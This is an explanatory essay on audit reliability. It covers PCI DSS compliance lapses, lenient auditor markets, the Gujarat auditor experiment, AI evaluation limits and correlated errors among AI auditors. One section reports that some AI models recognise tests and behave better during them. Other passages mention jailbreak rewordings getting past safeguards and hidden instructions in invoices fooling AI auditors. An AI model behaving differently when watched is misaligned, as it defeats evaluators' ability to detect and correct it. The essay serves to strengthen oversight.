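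An evaluator who sees only a model's answers has the same sampling problem as an auditor checking former employees' accounts. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. An evaluator who makes 1,000 such requests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public makes a million of them a day, the model will give dangerous help about 100 times a day. The number could be higher, because people who want dangerous help will keep rewording a request until it works.

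Running more tests helps find rare failures, but a model's answers alone may not show why it refused. The model may lack the dangerous knowledge, it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The reason matters if somebody steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter and may be able to train the refusals away.

With deeper access, evaluators can try to distinguish these cases. They can switch off the filter, give the model some extra training to see whether a hidden ability appears, or search its original training data for the test questions. If the answers were there, a good score may only show that the model memorised them, much as a scanning vendor could pass the PCI council's approval test by learning where the flaws were.

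Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the results of tests the company selected, and to protect their criteria from being gamed. Output tests are still worth running even without these safeguards, since a single dangerous answer proves the model can give one.

AI developers could also leave findings unrepaired, as Capita did. Suppose an evaluator finds a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The developer could block those exact phrases and report the problem as fixed, even though slightly different ones still work. It might also fix the chatbot but forget a coding tool that uses the same model. Evaluators can check for both problems by trying new variations on every product that uses the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending full audit reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.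 That would make it less likely that only one team learns of a serious finding.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found that some recent AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use and sometimes behave better when they do, a problem that scanning vendors mostly don't have. The clue may be a scenario that is too tidy, or an unlikely opportunity to do something forbidden. In some tests, a model's written reasoning has included the suspicion that it was being evaluated. The difference in behavior can arise without developers intending it, because training can reward a model for behaving well in situations that look like tests without making it behave equally well elsewhere.

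If a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, running more tests of the same kind won't help much. The model could pass 10,000 of them and still be dangerous in ordinary use, because the sampling arithmetic works only if the sampled cases resemble the rest. The firms that updated only the devices in their Cyber Essentials Plus sample did something similar on purpose. A fresh random sample can catch those firms, but new test questions don't solve the problem if the model recognises those as well.

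It is still unclear how much AI evaluation results are distorted when models recognise that they are being tested. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Bad behaviour in a test is still a warning, though a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic by basing them on records of how people use the model. They can also look inside the model for activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. For a commercial model, both methods usually need the developer's cooperation, because the developer holds the usage records and controls access to the model's internals.

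## Controls that lapse and systems that change after the audit

A firm that passes a thorough audit in January can let a control lapse in February, and its customers will probably rely on the certificate until the following January. The payment card industry has the best figures on how often this happens, because assessors often do an interim check some months before the annual PCI DSS assessment. A firm that has kept every control working should pass that check without repairing anything.

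### How many firms stay compliant

Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* gives the most direct measure of how often compliance lapses after an audit. Of the firms that had passed an annual assessment, only 28.6% were still fully compliant at their next interim check, less than a year later. The figure for all firms in the data was 20%.

Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* tracks the share of all assessed firms that were fully compliant at the interim check. Nearly all of these firms had passed an assessment before. The share peaked at 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019 and was 14.3% in 2023, the latest year in the series.

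| Year | Firms fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The fall in 2023 probably looks worse than it was. Verizon's percentages imply a sample of about 63 firms that year, nine of them fully compliant, and only about 34 firms the year before. Verizon also suspects firms were busy preparing for a new version of the standard. On average, firms in 2023 were missing fewer controls than those in 2019, although fewer had every control in place. The data come from the clients of six assessment companies, so Verizon doesn't claim they represent all firms.

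The most common failures in 2023 were fairly serious, although missing one control out of hundreds may not matter much. Assessors found problems with scans for known weaknesses at 38.5% of firms, with the inventory of systems at 27.7%, and with security patches at 24.6%. Firms did much better at encrypting card data sent over public networks, where 90.5% met every requirement. That difference makes sense if controls lapse mainly when people have to keep repeating them. Engineers can set up encryption once and mostly leave it alone, but somebody has to scan and patch systems for as long as the firm uses them.

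### Why controls lapse

Sometimes a control lapses because the person who operated it has left or changed roles. Security Management's *Payment Problems*, an article on Verizon's 2019 figures, lists changes in staff responsibilities among the reasons firms struggle with vulnerability scans. At Tarn Payroll, one engineer might schedule the scans and read the results. When she changes jobs, the scans keep running, but the software emails the results to an address that nobody checks.

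New equipment can also undo a control. Verizon gives the example of a firm that separates its card data from the rest of its network, then opens a branch or installs a Wi-Fi router without checking that the separation still works. Virtual servers cause a similar problem because engineers create them from templates. If the engineers patch the running servers but not the template, every new server has the old flaw. Sometimes the change starts with executives, who agree to a new way of selling without asking how it will affect security.

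Scheduled audits make the problem worse, because a busy security team that knows when the assessor is coming has a reason to put off scanning and checking controls until then. Some firms wait to scan until the month before they need a passing result, then find problems too complicated to fix in the 30 days allowed. Verizon describes a "fire and forget" approach in which firms install a control and then pay little attention to whether it works.

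### A model of lapses

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much protection firms lose between audits. If 28% of firms are still compliant 12 months after passing, and a compliant firm is equally likely to lapse in any month, the share still compliant after *t* months is e^(−0.106*t*). Half the firms have lapsed by about six and a half months, and the average firm is compliant for 57% of the year. If a check every quarter restored full compliance, that would rise to 86%.

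| How often a check restores compliance | Time compliant, if 28% remain after 12 months | Time compliant, if 28% remain after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 57% | 48% |
| Every six months | 74% | 67% |
| Quarterly | 86% | 81% |
| Monthly | 95% | 93% |

Verizon rechecked firms less than a year after they passed, so the true lapse rate may be higher than the rate used in the first calculation. The last column accounts for this possibility.

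The model also assumes, unrealistically, that firms never repair a lapse between checks and that each check finds every lapse and leads to an immediate repair. If firms find and fix some lapses themselves, the share of compliant firms could fall to about 30% within three months and then level off, which would make the yearly average closer to a third than to 57%. The model also treats an unsigned policy and an open database as equally bad. The model is more useful for comparing schedules for checks than for predicting how secure any firm will be.

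More frequent checks can lapse too. In 2023 a fifth of firms couldn't show that they had done all four quarterly external scans that PCI DSS requires. A quarterly check helps only if somebody notices when it is missed, and that person probably shouldn't be the one responsible for doing it.

### The breach at Target

An assessor certified the American retailer Target as PCI DSS compliant in September 2013, and attackers entered its network on 12 November. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses.

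The attackers first used an infected email to steal login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing and project management. It isn't clear how they then reached the tills, but by 30 November most of Target's tills were running a program that copied card numbers from memory before they were encrypted. The attackers took details of 40 million cards, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers.

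Target's security software detected the attackers before stolen data began leaving the network on 2 December. Its antivirus program flagged suspicious activity around 28 November, and a newer system from FireEye sent urgent alerts on 30 November and again when the attackers updated their software a few days later. Target had not set the FireEye system to delete malicious programs automatically, and its security team didn't act on the alerts. A quick response to the first alerts could have stopped the theft. Target learned of the breach only on 12 December, from the Department of Justice.

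The evidence that this was a lapse after a good audit is weak. In the model above, about four in five firms would still be compliant two months after passing. The attackers apparently exploited poor separation between suppliers' systems and the tills, and may have used a default account in Target's management software. Both weaknesses were probably there in September, since retailers tend to avoid rearranging their networks just before Christmas. The assessor may have missed them, or they may have been outside the part of the network that handled card data, which was all the assessor certified. Verizon found that none of the breached firms it investigated was fully compliant at the time, but this finding doesn't separate firms that had lapsed from firms that should never have passed.

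Target ignored alerts from its detection software on Thanksgiving weekend. An assessor in September could confirm that Target had the software and a team to watch it, but no audit could establish how that team would respond to an alert.

### AI systems that change between audits

AI systems can change much faster than a retailer's network. If Tarn's recruitment tool runs on another company's model, then in one week the supplier might update the model, a Tarn engineer might reword its instructions for judging candidates, and another might let it look up applicants online. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. If Tarn makes one change a week, and each has a 2% chance of making an audit's main finding false, the finding has about a 35% chance of still being true after a year.

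The tool's behaviour can also change without anyone editing it. Nannini and colleagues note that AI agents can accumulate memories and adjust to feedback while in use.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If Tarn retrained its tool every month on new hiring data, as described in its first assessment, it wouldn't normally need another. It would need one if it started using the tool to choose whom to dismiss. A new model from the supplier is harder to classify, because Tarn can't know whether the change affects compliance until it has tested the tool again.

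Since Tarn assesses itself, it also decides whether a change is substantial. It has good reason to describe its planned changes broadly at the start, so that almost any later change counts as foreseen. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on behaviour that changes during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace how the agent's behaviour is drifting. This is sensible, because a provider can't judge whether a change was substantial if it can't detect the change, though it may not realise that it is failing to meet the requirements.

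### Audit findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit finding come with "validity conditions", the facts that must remain true for readers to rely on it. These would include the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed significantly, the finding would automatically be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it again.

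An auditor might write that Tarn's tool selected men and women at similar rates when it used version 4 of the model and a particular set of instructions to screen applicants for office jobs in Britain. The finding would expire after six months, or sooner if Tarn changed the model or the instructions or began screening for other kinds of work. This has an important advantage over the AI Act's approach, because the auditor decides which changes are important before Tarn has a product to release.

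Deciding how large a change should suspend a finding is difficult. If every small edit does, customers will soon ignore the suspensions, and developers may put off useful security fixes. But a finding that is suspended only for a completely new model can remain in force long after it has stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system's abilities should trigger a new audit. A practical compromise would be to run a short, fixed set of tests after every change and call the auditor back if the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

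Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitoring a model's everyday behaviour automatically and continuously. They also suggest that an oversight body could publish each company's latest audit conclusions on a public website. Without something like that, people relying on a finding would have no easy way to learn that it had expired.

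### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah is trying a more gradual approach, in which human checks start strict and loosen as evidence builds up. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes acne prescriptions for patients who haven't seen a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

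Utah's agreement with the company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) runs for 12 months from launch. It relaxes certain state rules for the pilot and makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the product.

If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, they could rule out an error rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6%. That limit seems reasonable for acne creams but would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

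In another Utah pilot, an AI from a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, physicians review the AI's first 250 decisions before they take effect, and the AI passes this stage if they agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to more than 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. The second stage is much harder to pass by luck. An AI that physicians agreed with 98.5% of the time would have about a two in three chance of passing the first stage, but only about a 7% chance of passing the second.

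However, a physician can agree with the AI when it is wrong. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve it without much thought, particularly after a hundred sensible ones in a row. Physicians would provide better evidence if they decided some cases before seeing the AI's answer.

A change to the AI also weakens the evidence from earlier stages. If a company replaced its model after the 500th patient, the first 500 reviews would mostly describe a system it no longer used. The safest rule would be to send a substantially new version back to the first stage. Even without that rule, continued sampling offers some protection. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then about 10% at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will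 See You Now*. If that AI handled 200 renewals a week and an update made 5% of them wrong, weekly samples of 20 would have a 64% chance of including a mistake in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks.

Many physicians were not reassured by these stages. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day, and six months later it let Nolla begin.

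### Continuous monitoring

Software can check many controls far more often than people can. In the lapse model, a daily check that found and fixed every problem would keep firms compliant more than 99% of the time. Tarn could run a program every night to compare its staff list with its open accounts. This would cost almost nothing, and by morning it would find any account that should have been closed when an employee left.

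The US government is moving in this direction with FedRAMP, its programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. FedRAMP already required monthly vulnerability scans on top of annual assessments. A redesign announced in March 2025, called FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks of "key security indicators". FedRAMP has also been shifting from approving significant changes in advance to having providers report them. This should let providers improve their systems faster, but it also gives them more say over which changes count as significant, much as self-assessed providers have under the AI Act.

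The main objection to continuous monitoring is that it can keep measuring the wrong thing. Tarn's nightly program would never detect the shared administrator password, so Tarn would still be vulnerable after a year of reassuring results. Verizon warns that even some leading compliance software leaves out important measurements, so its users may not know about large blind spots. An annual auditor can miss the same things, but can also become curious about a problem that the program wasn't written to check, such as a shared password.

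AI monitoring has the same limitation. A developer could send its model the same 500 dangerous requests every night and count how many it refuses. This would quickly reveal that an update had broken a safeguard, but not that people had found a new wording that gets past it. Monitoring like this is better at detecting changes than at showing that a system is safe. It is therefore useful for enforcing validity conditions, but a poor replacement for an audit.

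Monitoring also helps only if somebody responds in time. Target's monitoring worked, and so did Capita's before its 2023 breach, but both companies reacted too late. Auditors could test the response by causing a small, harmless failure without warning the people on duty. At Tarn, the auditor could ask HR to record the departure of an invented employee whose account stays open, and time how long somebody takes to close it. An AI developer's auditor could switch off a safeguard, preferably on a holiday weekend, on a test copy of a model that the company monitors in the usual way.

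## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

In most certification schemes, the company under audit chooses its own auditor and negotiates and pays the fee. The customers who rely on the result usually have no say in the choice or the fee. An auditor can learn a lot about a company by switching off a safeguard on a holiday weekend, but the company may hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

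Suppose Tarn Payroll asks two accounting firms to quote for its next SOC 2 audit. The first wants $30,000 and three months, and plans to compare every open account with the staff list. The second wants $8,000, promises a report within three weeks and says none of its clients has ever received an unfavorable opinion. The hospital group will accept either report. Tarn's managers could choose the second firm without meaning to deceive anyone, since they have a contract to win and think their security is fine. If enough clients do the same, the first firm will have to test less or find other work.

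Garages in New York State have faced the same pressure over car inspections. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Those with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition pushed garages to give customers what they wanted, which was a pass, even though most of the people breathing the exhaust weren't customers.

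SOC 2 auditors describe something similar. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, reports that dozens of software vendors now sell tools for collecting audit evidence, and that some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Some vendors also refer their clients to accounting firms. An accountant who depends on those referrals has to please both the vendor and the client, who both want the report quickly. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a provider would be the same apart from the client's logo.

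O'Brien's firm competes with the cheap providers, so he isn't neutral. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and easier for small firms to afford. They have a point, because software that reads every account directly from a client's systems produces better evidence than a folder of screenshots.

Factory audits provide better evidence on how payment affects what auditors report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when their team included someone who had audited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male. The researchers couldn't see how many violations each factory had, so part of the difference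 may be because better factories are more willing to pay for audits. But the results suggest that a scheme should change the individual auditors regularly, without replacing them with novices.

Lax certification also affects who applies. Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Using data on which sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads, he found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous shop does, so if the certifier barely checks, dubious sites will be the most eager to buy one. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

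### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco start-up, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. On 19 March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of helping hundreds of clients fake their compliance. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver claims to work for one of those clients and to have exchanged information with people at others.

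By this account, Delve's platform came with prewritten security policies, a list of risks and board meeting minutes, all of which the client could accept by clicking. A web page advertising the client's security was ready to publish before the client had done any work. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once the client mentioned a competitor, and the lower price also included ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid for the testing at $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the client got only an automated scan.

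DeepDelver also admits that the client knew its new policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them. If that is true, the client was partly responsible. It wanted something to show its own customers, and Delve offered that at a low price.

The most serious allegations are based on a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a compliance vendor's summary, says 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. It repeats the claim that the drafts contained the auditors' test results and conclusions before the clients had supplied any evidence. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through two audit firms, and that these firms approved the reports without real checks.

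Delve denies this. Its *Response to misleading claims* describes the company as an automation platform that gives clients a draft to edit, and says that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. "We have never signed an audit report," Delve said in April (Infinity Compliance, 2026). Accorp, one of the two audit firms, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. Infinity Compliance also reports that Delve has since parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, but the split isn't a finding of fraud. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

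Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarity, because software that drafts reports will reuse wording and the leaked files were drafts. It doesn't explain as well why an honest draft would contain the results of tests that nobody had yet done, if the files did contain them. An investigator could settle much of this by comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers. If an auditor signed hundreds of reports that described the same tests, sample sizes and results, there would be reason to doubt the audits, whoever wrote the reports.

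### The attack on LiteLLM

Five days after DeepDelver's article appeared, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords. LiteLLM is free software that programmers use to send requests to many companies' AI models. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the company behind LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications through Delve.

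The attackers uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. These versions searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers, then sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, while *When security scanners become the weapon*, a timeline by the security company Integrity360, says PyPI blocked downloads about three hours after the first release. Researchers at another company discovered the attack only because a mistake in the malware crashed their system.

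LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for weaknesses. Attackers, possibly the same ones, had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

An honest audit probably wouldn't have prevented the LiteLLM breach. An auditor who asked whether LiteLLM scanned its code would have seen Trivy running and recorded a control that worked. Few clients would have written a SOC 2 control for their security scanner being compromised. The certifications may also have covered only LiteLLM's hosted service, whose users were unaffected, and not the free package.

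A curious auditor could still have asked who was able to publish a new version and which other programs could read the credentials. SOC 2's broad access criteria allow these questions but don't require them. LiteLLM has since isolated the parts of its release process from each other, which suggests the questions would have been useful. But the attack is weak evidence about whether the allegations against Delve are true, since a firm with a rigorous auditor could easily have suffered it too. LiteLLM nevertheless dropped Delve and is seeking new certifications through another company, according to Briefly's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

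### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that the way auditors are paid corrupts audits, and that changing it helps, comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new arrangement, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

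- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Engineers also repeated measurements at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare the usual audit reports with the real emissions.

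The usual reports were mostly made up. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. A suspiciously large number of readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without looking too good.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported accurately on the factories assigned to them but continued to report too favorably on the ones that had hired them, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

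The factories also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this moderate improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator could shut those factories down, so their owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. Honest audits might have changed little if nobody had acted on them. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

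The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have had little effect if the auditors had still expected the factory to pay them, and a fixed fee alone might have led auditors to put in little effort. The repeat measurements look particularly important for schemes that copy only the cheaper parts of the design.

 

A scheme that assigned auditors at random but never repeated their work would be one of these, and shouldn't expect Gujarat's results.

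Security audits would be harder to reform in this way, because no instrument measures how secure a company is the way a probe in a chimney measures pollution. An independent checker could still repeat particular tests, such as comparing Tarn's open accounts with its staff list. Somebody also needs the authority to assign auditors and collect the fees. The card companies could do this for PCI DSS and the South Korean government could for ISMS-P, but nobody has that authority over SOC 2. The closest substitute might be for several large customers to choose an auditor together and share the cost.

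### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Some regulators delegate certification work to the company being certified. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. The plane's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. This happened on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

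In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 people to oversee about 1,500 of these employees.

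Delegation is defensible because Boeing's engineers know its planes better than any outsider, the FAA could never hire enough people to replace them, and flying had become very safe under this system. The crashes don't show that every delegated check is worthless. But the employees who do the checks need protection from their managers, and the regulator needs enough experts to notice when something is missing. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbids companies to interfere with their work. Self-assessment under the EU AI Act goes further than the FAA's system, since the employees who assess a high-risk AI system don't formally act for the regulator.

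### Inspecting the auditors

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines some of their work, normally every three years. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest as the firm it reviews.

The AICPA tightened these reviews after complaints about mass-produced reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, reviewers may now select about five audits by different partners and compare them. If they find identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, they are likely to classify the audits as "nonconforming". The firm may have to fix its procedures or pay for outside reviews. The AICPA also planned to begin contacting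 reviewers in June 2026 ahead of their examinations of firms with SOC 2 clients.

Comparing five files should expose a firm that copies every report, but it is much less likely to catch occasional copying. If a firm copied a fifth of its reports from one template, five files picked at random would include at least two copies only about a quarter of the time. Reviewers would do better to run all of a firm's reports through software that looks for matching passages, then repeat some of the tests in the suspicious ones.

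The PCAOB oversees auditors of US-listed companies more strictly. It chooses which audits to inspect, and a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds it. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies' auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because their countries had refused to allow inspections. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it suggests that auditors are tougher when someone may check their work.

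Auditors can also cheat when their own work is inspected. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect and improved the paperwork for those audits beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An overseer therefore has to keep secret which audits it will inspect. It should also repeat some of the audit work itself, because an auditor can tidy a file much more easily than a client's network.

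### AI evaluators and access to models

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Most work for a handful of non-profits and government institutes. At the start of 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

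A small pool of evaluators has one modest advantage, which is that developers have few lenient ones to choose from. But one of the exemptions in the EU's code of practice is for developers that can't find a suitable outside evaluator, and a small pool makes that claim more plausible when a developer simply doesn't want to be evaluated. A new overseer of AI auditors would also have to recruit from the same few hundred people.

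These evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Many get some or all of their funding from donations, but even an evaluator that took no money from AI companies would need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Developers mostly take part voluntarily, so an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the fear of losing access affects a report, because they never see what an evaluator chose to leave out.

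Central payment would not be enough for AI, because evaluators would also need a right of access. In Gujarat, the law already required factories to have an audit, so an honest auditor didn't have to worry about being refused entry. The EU's AI Office is one of the few bodies that can demand similar access to AI systems. For ordinary high-risk systems in the EU, a provider that needs a notified body can still generally choose which one to hire. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers of AI management systems to be impartial, but their clients still pay them.

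Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, that contracts have standard terms, and that people have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. They also propose an accreditation programme to test auditors' competence, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

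They also list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large business customers and an industry levy as other ways to pay for audits. They think there is too little evidence to recommend one. That seems too cautious about the regulator's pool, which is close to what worked in Gujarat. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they pay when something goes wrong, but they pay only up to the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount in a $60 million accident as in a $60 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for the deep audits that would prevent the worst disasters.

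Meanwhile, the market is growing under the existing arrangement. AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* page announced an AI assurance service with AIUC, the insurance and certification company, in October 2026. Accountants have long experience with audit rules, which AI evaluators mostly lack. But if AI developers can choose among hundreds of accounting firms, those firms could easily end up competing on price and speed, which is already a problem in SOC 2 audits.

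### AI auditors that make the same mistakes

Because human experts are scarce, companies will be tempted to use AI systems to audit other AI systems. An AI auditor can read every record instead of a sample, and it has no financial interest in being rehired. But it may be built on the same model as the system it is checking, or a closely related one. In that case, a hidden instruction in an invoice that fools one will probably fool the other.

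Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how much extra auditors are worth when they make the same mistakes:

effective opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of auditors and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The formula comes from survey statistics. If n judgements have independent random errors, the variance of their average is 1/n times that of a single judgement. If the errors are correlated, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judgement. The number of effective opinions is the number of independent auditors whose average would have the same variance, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Nine auditors with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent auditors.

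| Correlation between errors | 3 auditors | 9 auditors | 100 auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

If the correlation between auditors' errors is r, any number of auditors is equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones, or two when r = 0.5. Correlation also weakens a second check. Suppose an AI agent and its AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both, but 5.5% do when r = 0.5.

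Measured correlations are not far below that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common answer among 100 people who had judged the same pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

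Some of those shared errors may be correct answers, because 100 people can also be wrong about an ambiguous sentence. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and judging sentences isn't the same as auditing. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in another test, where ten models whose weights anyone can download were worth only 3.5 independent judges. The researchers had predicted that models from the same family would share more errors, but family did not explain most of the overlap. Hiring an auditor built on another company's model is still sensible, though it may help less than people expect. The formula is also an approximation, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it applies directly to raw error rates only if every judge's errors vary equally.

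Ghanem and Al-Bander want every audit to carry three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls and pays the auditor, how few components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade, so a regulator's own auditor would score zero if it ran on the same model as the system it audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with an agent that checks invoices. In their model, an internal team using a second agent from the same family finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, even among the kinds of fault the second agent could in principle detect. The second agent catches about a tenth of them, and the team reports 60% of those. Both figures depend on assumptions the two chose, so 5.9% is not a measurement. An outside firm does far better in the same model if it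 uses another company's AI, tamper-proof records and an ordinary program that matches each invoice to its order.

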